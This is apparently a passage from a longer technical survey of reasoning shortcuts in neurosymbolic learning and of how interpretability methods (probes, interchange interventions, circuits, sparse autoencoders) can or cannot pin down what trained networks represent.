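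Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. A shortcut is easy to check once somebody has found it, but showing that none exists may require a search through all the maps. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting a formula's solutions, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast for every task, although many particular tasks are easy.

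Takemura and colleagues open with an example that has four kinds of image, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules are that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. If different images must get different digits, eight maps from images to digits satisfy the rules, because either pair can be 0 and 3, the other pair is then 1 and 2, and each pair can go in either order. If a person labels n₁ as 1, then n₂ must be 2 and only two maps remain. (The paper gives four, which is correct if different images may share a digit.) A label for n₀ settles the rest, so two labels are enough to choose among the eight maps. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of maps. In the worst case, people have to label every kind of image on which the maps disagree.

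A quick test that only tries swapping two concepts at a time can detect shortcuts but cannot rule them out. Suppose a network numbers the three phases of a signal 0, 1 and 2, and the rules are that 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1, and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rules, but adding one to all of them, so that 2 becomes 0, preserves them.

### Shortcuts as unintended structures

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) describe the problem in terms of logic programming. The rules are a logic program, and a trained network supplies an interpretation of its symbols. A shortcut is a structure that satisfies the program but isn't the intended one. A logic program with a unique least structure avoids unwanted objects, but here the network determines which basic facts are true, and the rules are only used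 to check whether those facts fit.

One of their tasks, MNIST-Half, has handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and only four kinds of sum: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other two leave three possibilities:

| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each wrong reading gives two different digits the same value. In the second row, 2 and 4 are both read as 3, and in the third row, 1 and 3 are both read as 1. Requiring different digits to have different readings would therefore remove both shortcuts.

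Takemura and Inoue also study rules that a network satisfies by making their "if" part false. In one experiment, a network learns to recognise digits without any labelled 6s. Instead it has a rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about 6s.

Their method ties each output of the network to exactly one basic statement, such as "these two images show 2 and 3", so that when a rule is violated, training changes the outputs responsible. In their tests on handwritten digits, the method significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut compared with systems that use softer probabilities. It does this by influencing which solution training finds, but the two wrong readings of MNIST-Half still satisfy all four rules.

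### Remedies without concept labels

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies, most of which change the rules, the training objective or the network.

Training a system on several tasks that share concepts can exclude some unintended readings. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also requiring the system to output whether the first digit is greater than the second excludes some of the 60 readings, but not the one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Using the product as the second answer instead also leaves a wrong reading, since a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20. Marconato and colleagues, who recommend the product, are therefore mistaken when they state that it leaves only the intended reading. Sum, product and comparison together exclude every wrong reading of these two examples.

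Training can also require the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts. It must then give different digits different concepts, which would solve MNIST-Half. The network can still swap concepts, because a second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is "1". Rebuilding whole street scenes is also much harder than rebuilding digits. Other objectives, such as rewarding the network for using all its concept values equally often, take little compute but don't guarantee that the count falls.

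If the network has only swapped or reordered the concepts, people can rename them afterwards. In the exclusive-or task, a single labelled bit would be enough. As with the identifiability theorems, renaming works only if the learned concepts match the true ones apart from their names, so it would not fix a network that outputs 6 for two different digits.

When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks on the same task and rewards them for finding different solutions. In the driving task, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another the reverse, while all of them agree about green lights. People can use this disagreement to decide which concepts to distrust or to label first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks could all have found the same shortcut.

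A single network often cannot represent this uncertainty. Suppose the input to the exclusive-or task is 10. To account for the swap, a network should give probability ½ to 10 and ½ to 01. But many systems treat the concepts as independent, so they can at best give each bit an even chance of being 1. This gives probability ¼ to 11, which gives the wrong answer. Training on answers therefore pushes such a network to assign high probability to one of the two readings, whether or not it is correct.

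### One labelled example per concept

A few concept labels can do more than any of these. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use labelled examples as fixed points of comparison. Their network turns each input into a vector z. For each concept c, the average vector of its labelled examples is the concept's prototype, p_c. The system then computes the probability of a concept from the distances to the prototypes:

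p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ_{c′} exp(−‖z − p_{c′}‖²).

Training on the rules continues as before, but each change now also depends on which prototypes the input is close to. In an ordinary network, a violated rule affects unlabelled inputs regardless of what they resemble. Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate the difference for a picture of a dog whose vector is closest to the "dog" prototype. With prototypes, the error signals for dog, cat, duck and shark have sizes of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, whereas in the ordinary network all four are about 1.

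The experiments measured concept quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's reported concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts it finds. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score of DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, rose from 4 to 96 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and from 25 to 94 per cent on Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes.

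A single example can have such a large effect if the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster. The rules don't determine which cluster belongs to which concept, but labelling one member identifies the concept for the whole cluster. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under this assumption, prototypes reduce the number of possible shortcuts. Concepts without any example can get a provisional prototype near the others, as long as at least two of the alternatives have labels.

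Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on the driving task, which uses street scenes, but in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, prototypes do not remove all of the task's shortcuts. The other three remedies that researchers have evaluated on this task, including ordinary concept labels, do not remove them all either. Part of the difficulty may be that a picture of a red light also contains a road, other cars and perhaps a pedestrian, and one label does not show which of these it refers to. In principle, a flexible network can also fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination.

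### Named units that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck network also passes its information through named units, but a classifier learned from data replaces the fixed rules, which removes a constraint on what the units mean. In the sum task, a network could swap 0 and 1, and the classifier could learn to compute 2 − c₁ − c₂, which would always give the correct sum. Designers therefore usually train the units on concept labels.

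Even then, a unit can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the unit *has wings* outputs 0.9 for sparrows and 0.8 for gulls. Both values correctly indicate wings, but the classifier can use the difference between them to tell the two birds apart. Researchers call this leakage. Someone who reads the explanation "it has wings" would not know that the unit's value also indicated the species.

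In an extreme case, the units need no meaning at all. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite earlier findings that a network can remain accurate even when its concept layer has random weights. Simple algebra explains why. Let φ(x) be the d features that the network extracts from a picture, W_C the matrix that turns them into concept values and W_F the classifier. The network's output is W_F W_C φ(x). Suppose an ordinary classifier W works well on the features directly. If there are at least d concept units, a random W_C almost certainly has a matrix L that undoes it, so that LW_C is the identity. Choosing W_F = WL then gives

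W_F W_C φ(x) = W L W_C φ(x) = W φ(x).

The network classifies exactly as well as the ordinary one, although its "concepts" are random mixtures of features. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after.

Shi and colleagues remove the learned classifier. Their network computes concept values for the picture and for a text such as "a sparrow", and compares the two lists. It ignores negative values and uses only the few concepts that contribute most. With about five concepts per prediction, it reached an average accuracy of 71.08 per cent on four benchmarks, slightly above the best earlier method. Five numbers can carry less hidden information than hundreds, but this accuracy does not measure whether each unit represents the concept it is named after. The picture labels also came from an automatic object detector, so a unit could learn the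 detector's mistakes along with the concept.

### Concept-Grounded World Models

The systems described so far answer questions about single inputs. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a world-model that has to predict and plan. In a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), a neural encoder turns an image into truth values for statements such as "the agent is in this cell" or "this cell is a wall". People write the rules for how the state changes, so only the encoder learns.

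Andreoni and colleagues tested it on two games played on a grid. In Ice Slider, an agent slides until something stops it. In the hardest training version of Two Rooms, the agent has to step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. The rules are written in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays in the same cell, the next cell to the right is a wall.

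The training data contain images and actions but no labels for cells. In Two Rooms, each complete sequence of moves has only three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. These labels and the rules prevent many mix-ups between concepts. For example, goal and lava both end the game, but they have separate labels, and there is exactly one goal. The encoder computes each cell's truth values only from that cell's pixels, using the same weights for every cell, so it cannot reverse the grid the way the shelf names reversed the row.

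Training needs a rule to have degrees of truth. If the "if" part has the value a and the "then" part the value b, both between 0 and 1, one common definition gives the whole rule the value

1 − a + ab.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 early in training, so the rule about walls has the value 0.55. Raising b to 1 would make the rule completely true, and so would lowering a to 0. A small decrease in a raises the value by 0.9 times the decrease, while a small increase in b raises it by only 0.5 times the increase. Training therefore tends to make the "if" part false. In the example, the encoder stops detecting the agent, as the digit network stopped detecting 9s. This violates another rule, which requires exactly one agent, but training can still get stuck there.

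Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the training signal to the "if" part of such rules. The rule about walls can then change the encoder's output for walls but not for the agent. They also add a term that keeps truth values from settling near 0 or 1 too early. The table shows the average F1 scores over ten runs in Two Rooms, after training on 3,200 sequences.

| System | Concepts read from the image | After 40 predicted steps |
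|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM, training signal not blocked | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CGWM, without the extra term | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | 1.00 | 0.95 |

NeSy-MM, another neuro-symbolic system, had the same rules and labels as CGWM. Good rules are therefore not enough if training fails to find a solution that satisfies them. The failures in Ice Slider support this explanation. Without the extra term, seven of ten runs on the largest training set satisfied the rules, and all seven had perfect concepts. The other three got stuck before they satisfied the rules, so their failures were not shortcuts.

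LeWM, which learns its dynamics, has no named concepts, so the researchers had to train a separate linear reader on the true concepts to score it. LeWM's predictions got worse the further ahead it predicted, especially for things that move or change. With only 50 training sequences, its score for these fell from 1.00 to 0.57 after 40 steps, while CGWM's stayed at 0.98.

CGWM also planned better. It solved 96.3 per cent of the test games in the hardest training version of Two Rooms, and 88.4 per cent when there was three times as much lava. Andreoni and colleagues then changed the door so that it kept opening and closing. They gave CGWM the new transition rules without retraining its encoder, and it solved 94.9 per cent of these games, while LeWM solved 7.2 per cent. The comparison favours CGWM, because LeWM had learned how the old door worked and was not given the new rules. But CGWM's result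 does show a benefit of correctly grounded concepts, since the encoder's *door* still meant "door" under rules that were not used to train it.

All of this assumes that people know the complete rules of the world, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that every image shows the whole state. A grid game can meet these conditions, but in a real warehouse, goods fall over, shelves hide what is behind them, and nobody has written down everything that can happen. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning the missing rules from data, but warn that reasoning shortcuts may return when the knowledge is weaker.

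## Measurements of trained neural networks

Most trained networks have no named concepts. A trained language model is a set of billions of numbers. Researchers can find out whether it represents, say, the direction a robot is facing only by examining its activations, the values its units take while it processes an input.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used probes to read positions and speeds from learned world-models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it, or the probe may compute the quantity itself. For example, a flexible probe can learn to predict whether two bits in a layer differ, even if the network never compares them. Researchers have tried to limit how much a probe can memorise, or to weigh its accuracy against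 its complexity. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the debate about which probes to trust was never settled.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input but replace some of its activations with those from a different input, the source. If the network follows a hypothesized algorithm and the replaced activations represent one of the algorithm's variables, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would if that variable took its value from the source input.

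Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second does), and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. A small network can do the same for inputs of 0 and 1. Its hidden units compute a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|, and its output is

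max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

When the base input is 0, 0, 0, 0, both pairs match, so a and b are zero and the answer is "yes". If we replace the value of a with its value from a source input whose first pair is 1, 0, the output becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". The algorithm gives the same answer if we make B₁ false and leave B₂ true.

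Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every intervention considered, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The definition of a faithful world-model has a similar form, with actions in place of interventions.

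Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units, so researchers use an alignment map φ, a one-to-one function that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

A method called distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's. Earlier work had found no set of individual units that represented B₁ or B₂ in a network trained on the matching task, but Geiger and colleagues report that rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to reveal them.

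### Any algorithm on any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be one. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with texts or digital images.
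- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the variables take on real inputs, or after other such interventions. The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

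1. Countably many inputs produce countably many activation vectors. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can give each vector its own code number. In fact, φ can put a code in every coordinate, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole vector.
2. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of any variable in any algorithm. If nobody intervenes, φ⁻¹ restores the original activations and the network behaves as before.
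3. An intervention combines codes from different inputs. The combination is new, so we have not yet decided what φ⁻¹ does with it. But it contains all the information needed to work out what the algorithm would answer.
4. Uncountably many activation vectors lead to that answer, because a small enough change to one of them doesn't alter which answer wins. We have used only countably many, so we pick an unused one and let φ⁻¹ send the combination there.

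Suppose a network reports whether two bits differ. Give the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and repeat each code in two coordinates, so that 00 becomes (1, 1) and 10 becomes (3, 3). With base 00 and source 10, swapping in the source's first coordinate turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). If our algorithm keeps the *first* bit in that coordinate, the swap changes the first bit to 1 and leaves the second at 0, so the answer should be "different". We therefore set φ⁻¹(3, 1) to unused activations that make the network answer "different". If a rival algorithm keeps the *second* bit there, both bits are 0 after the swap, so we choose unused activations that make the network answer "same". Each algorithm fits the same network perfectly under its own choice of φ.

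The map is in effect a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. As in Putnam's permutation argument, an unrestricted rule for translating between two things can compensate for any difference between them. Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the number of unused vectors is finite, though enormous. The theorem also doesn't imply that training would find such a map, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others.

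Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. On the matching task, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the variables are easier to find early on, but the difference disappeared with a more complex map. Such a map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights. For one rival algorithm, which copies the first object, no map did better than about 50 per cent, probably because the maps were not complex enough.

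They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task at all, so the maps must have supplied the ability to do it. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

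The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, which showed that it had not captured a general variable for the order of names.

### Many circuits, many readings

Ambiguity can arise even without complicated maps. Some researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then try to work out what each part computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search thoroughly to test whether this approach gives a unique answer.

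Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. Simple logic gates can compute exclusive-or in several ways. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" have different intermediate steps. The network contained 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly. Each had on average about 536 consistent readings, in which every unit acts as a logic gate, for a total of 45,543, not counting readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1. The researchers also searched the network for places that matched two candidate algorithms under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

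The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, much as extra tasks ruled out some reasoning shortcuts.

These networks have only two input bits, so there is very little behaviour to constrain the readings, and many of the readings may differ only slightly. A network with far more varied inputs might allow fewer. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but nobody can do a full count for a large language model. The result is hard to dismiss because the circuit readings only divide each unit's range of values into a part that means 0 and a part that means 1, so a ban on complicated maps would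 not remove them.

### Whether to allow only linear maps

Researchers usually respond to the theorem by restricting φ, most often to linear functions such as rotations. A rotation cannot hold a lookup table covering many inputs, so a good fit is informative. There is also reason to expect linear encoding, because each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and can easily pick out a quantity that lies along one direction. Linear methods have found variables for sentiment, arithmetic, syntax and much else in language models, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable needed a non-linear map.

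The Pythia tests support the same conclusion. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but they could not turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map's accuracy can come partly from the map.

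Searching a network only with linear maps may miss information, because networks are non-linear and nothing guarantees that they store everything linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence use the direction of a vector to store a symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. If we searched these networks only with linear maps, we could wrongly conclude that they don't store the positions.

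A failed linear search can also mean that we looked for the wrong concept. Researchers who trained a network on moves in the board game Othello needed a non-linear probe to read which squares were black and which were white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works if it looks for "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but only the second matches how the network stores it. Restricting the search to linear probes therefore favours some ontologies over others. This is a little like Lewis's naturalness, except that what counts as natural depends on the network.

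Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave restrictions out of the definition of what a network computes. Even a strange map lets someone control the network, because they can set a variable and get the predicted result. They argue that restrictions matter for explanation. People want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a map that works only on the inputs used to build it doesn't help them predict that. If the network really has a variable for "these two match", the variable should also work for pairs of arrows or currency symbols. In one study they cite, variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

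This is a better standard than linearity alone because it correctly rules out the Pythia map that failed on new names and allows non-linear variables that pass the test. It can't show that only one reading is right, since two readings may agree on every new input anyone tries.

Mistakes also make it harder to determine what a network's state means. Chalmers's conditions for representation were information and use, and Geiger and colleagues add that a state must be able to *mis*represent. Suppose a network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We could interpret its variable as meaning "match" and being wrong about that pair, or as meaning "match, or that particular pair" and always being right. The second reading fits the network's behaviour better, so we need some other reason to prefer the first, such as its simplicity or that further training tends to correct the error.

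### Letting the data choose the features

So far the researcher has supplied the concepts and searched for them. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts a list of features from the activations, and people name them afterwards. It has two parts:

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + b′.

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, and σ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as x̂, a sum of a few columns of the dictionary D. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column, or feature, is a direction in the network's activation space, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to adverbs of frequency, another to percentage signs.

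If these features were the network's own concepts, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared.

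In a smaller model with 32,000 features, the figure was 42 per cent. Even with nine seeds, on average about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a single run evidently misses features that people would find meaningful. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the entries in z instead of keeping a fixed number of them, was considerably more consistent across seeds.

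In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain a complete list of basic features. They added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, which showed that it had been missing information. Others overlapped with features it already had, often by combining several of them. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the dictionary, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

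The training objective helps explain this. Suppose the data consist of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only one active feature. Training rewards having fewer active features, so a larger dictionary tends to contain "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Both dictionaries describe the same things, and the activations alone give no reason to prefer either. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

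### Stable subspaces and more stable autoencoders

A feature that does not reappear in another training run may be an accident of training, or it may be one of several ways to describe something real. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. These figures are more encouraging than the 30 per cent for Llama, but the language model, dictionary and method of matching features all differed.

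Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number of unstable features roughly made up for how rarely they are active. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments.

As a group, however, the unstable features from one run covered directions that also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The data determined the plane but not which directions in it to use, as with the cart's rotated position and speed.

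This plausibly explains some of the instability in real networks, though the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. The evidence from GPT-2 is less striking than the artificial example. By one measure of effective dimension, GPT-2's unstable features spread over about 60 per cent of the available directions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies in such a large region is little help in working out what it means.

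As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated explanations of features could still score well. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is part of what the network has learned. Whether the feature reappears across runs is a better test.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to remove the instability by design. They point out that even a fixed dictionary may not be enough. Suppose it contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation vector (1, 1) is then the sum of the first two, but it is also √2 times the third, and two encoders could choose differently. To exclude this, features that occur in the same or in different inputs must be distinct enough when taken together. The condition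 is that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, whenever the active entries of z come from the combined active entries of two observed inputs. If the reconstruction is also nearly perfect and the features occur in varied enough combinations, Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs must find almost the same dictionary and the same values of z, apart from the order and signs of the features.

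Unlike a standard autoencoder, this one allows negative entries in z, adds a penalty for violating the condition, and uses an encoder that refines its output in five steps. The table shows how closely the sets of active features matched between two runs, where 1 is a complete match. Pythia-160M is a language model and DINOv2 processes images.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
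|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative entries | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty too | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On artificial data, where a true dictionary exists, the full version is almost perfectly stable. On real activations, it is less stable than the standard version, although it reconstructs them better. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Alternatively, real activations may not be sums of a few fixed features, in which case there is no single dictionary to find. The simpler changes helped on real data but left considerable disagreement.

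### Probing for the wrong meanings

Some meanings can still be recovered. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard designed one of the best tests of this in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a language model only to predict the next token in text containing short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed examples of the grid at the start and end, but the text never described what happened between instructions. Jin and Rinard then trained a linear probe to read the robot's intermediate states from the model's activations as the model wrote a program.

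The probe succeeded, and its accuracy rose along with the language model's ability to write correct programs. But the activations might have only recorded the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out their effects. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs the same but changed what the instructions meant. For example, "move" might now mean "turn right" and vice versa. Each program would still determine a series of robot states, but a different one. If the activations only recorded the text, a new probe should learn the altered states about as easily as the true ones. The new probe did significantly worse, so the language model had already partly interpreted the instructions, using their true meanings.

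The comparison is informative because it holds the probe's power constant. We can test alignment maps the same way, by fitting the same kind of map to an algorithm we have no reason to expect the network to follow. A lookup table would fit this algorithm as well as the proposed one.

The interpretations this test can rule out depend on which alterations researchers try. The test can show that a network represents turning rather than moving. But if researchers swapped left and right throughout, a probe could learn the altered states just as easily by swapping two labels, so the test can't rule out the reversed interpretation.

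### Whether networks converge

If different networks arrive at the same representation, that is some evidence that the data determined it, rather than an accident of training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures and used a vision network to find the pictures most similar to each one. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models had more overlap with vision networks. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether the gap between that score and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

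In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues translated the vectors that one text network produces into those of another, without ever seeing both networks' vectors for the same text. They relied on the shapes of the two collections of vectors. This works only if the shapes are similar and have few symmetries. A perfectly round cloud of points, for example, would fit a copy of itself in any rotation, so its shape could not show which points correspond. Where two networks share a rich structure, that structure alone can match the parts of one representation to the parts of the other. The match can carry meanings from one network to the other only if people already know what the first network's vectors stand for.

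The main criticism comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the networks are no more similar. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. There was still agreement about which items are close neighbours, including between text and images, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

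Agreement about neighbours is a modest form of convergence. It suggests that networks tend to group similar things together, which would help someone find the region of a representation that concerns diamonds. It doesn't imply that the networks have the same variables, or that any of them has a natural latent for the diamond's presence. Networks trained on similar data may also share mistakes, such as representing a picture of a diamond in place of the diamond.

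### Conflicts with human concepts

A network's representation may also contain distinctions that people's concepts leave out. *Concept Frustration* (2026) describes a conflict this can cause. The network has a concept that is missing from the fixed list people use to describe the data. The missing concept affects how the listed ones are related, and no arrangement of the listed concepts alone can make those relations consistent.

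Suppose people label crates only as heavy or light and as fragile or sturdy. Among crates of glassware, the heavier ones are more fragile because they contain more glass, but among crates of tools, the heavier ones are sturdier. A network that represents what the crates contain can capture both patterns. Someone who has only the two labels will find that heavier crates are sometimes more fragile and sometimes sturdier, and can't tell when to expect which.

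The method compares the relations between human-labelled concepts with the relations between features extracted from the network, and gives more weight to directions that matter for the task. This weighted comparison revealed the conflict in both artificial data and real language and vision tasks, while ordinary distances between the vectors did not. Adding the missing concept to the human list brought the two sets of relations closer.

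Before anyone writes a safety rule in an ontology, this method can show the designer that the ontology needs another concept. The method needs correct labels for the concepts people already have, and like the shelf axioms, it can't detect reversed names.
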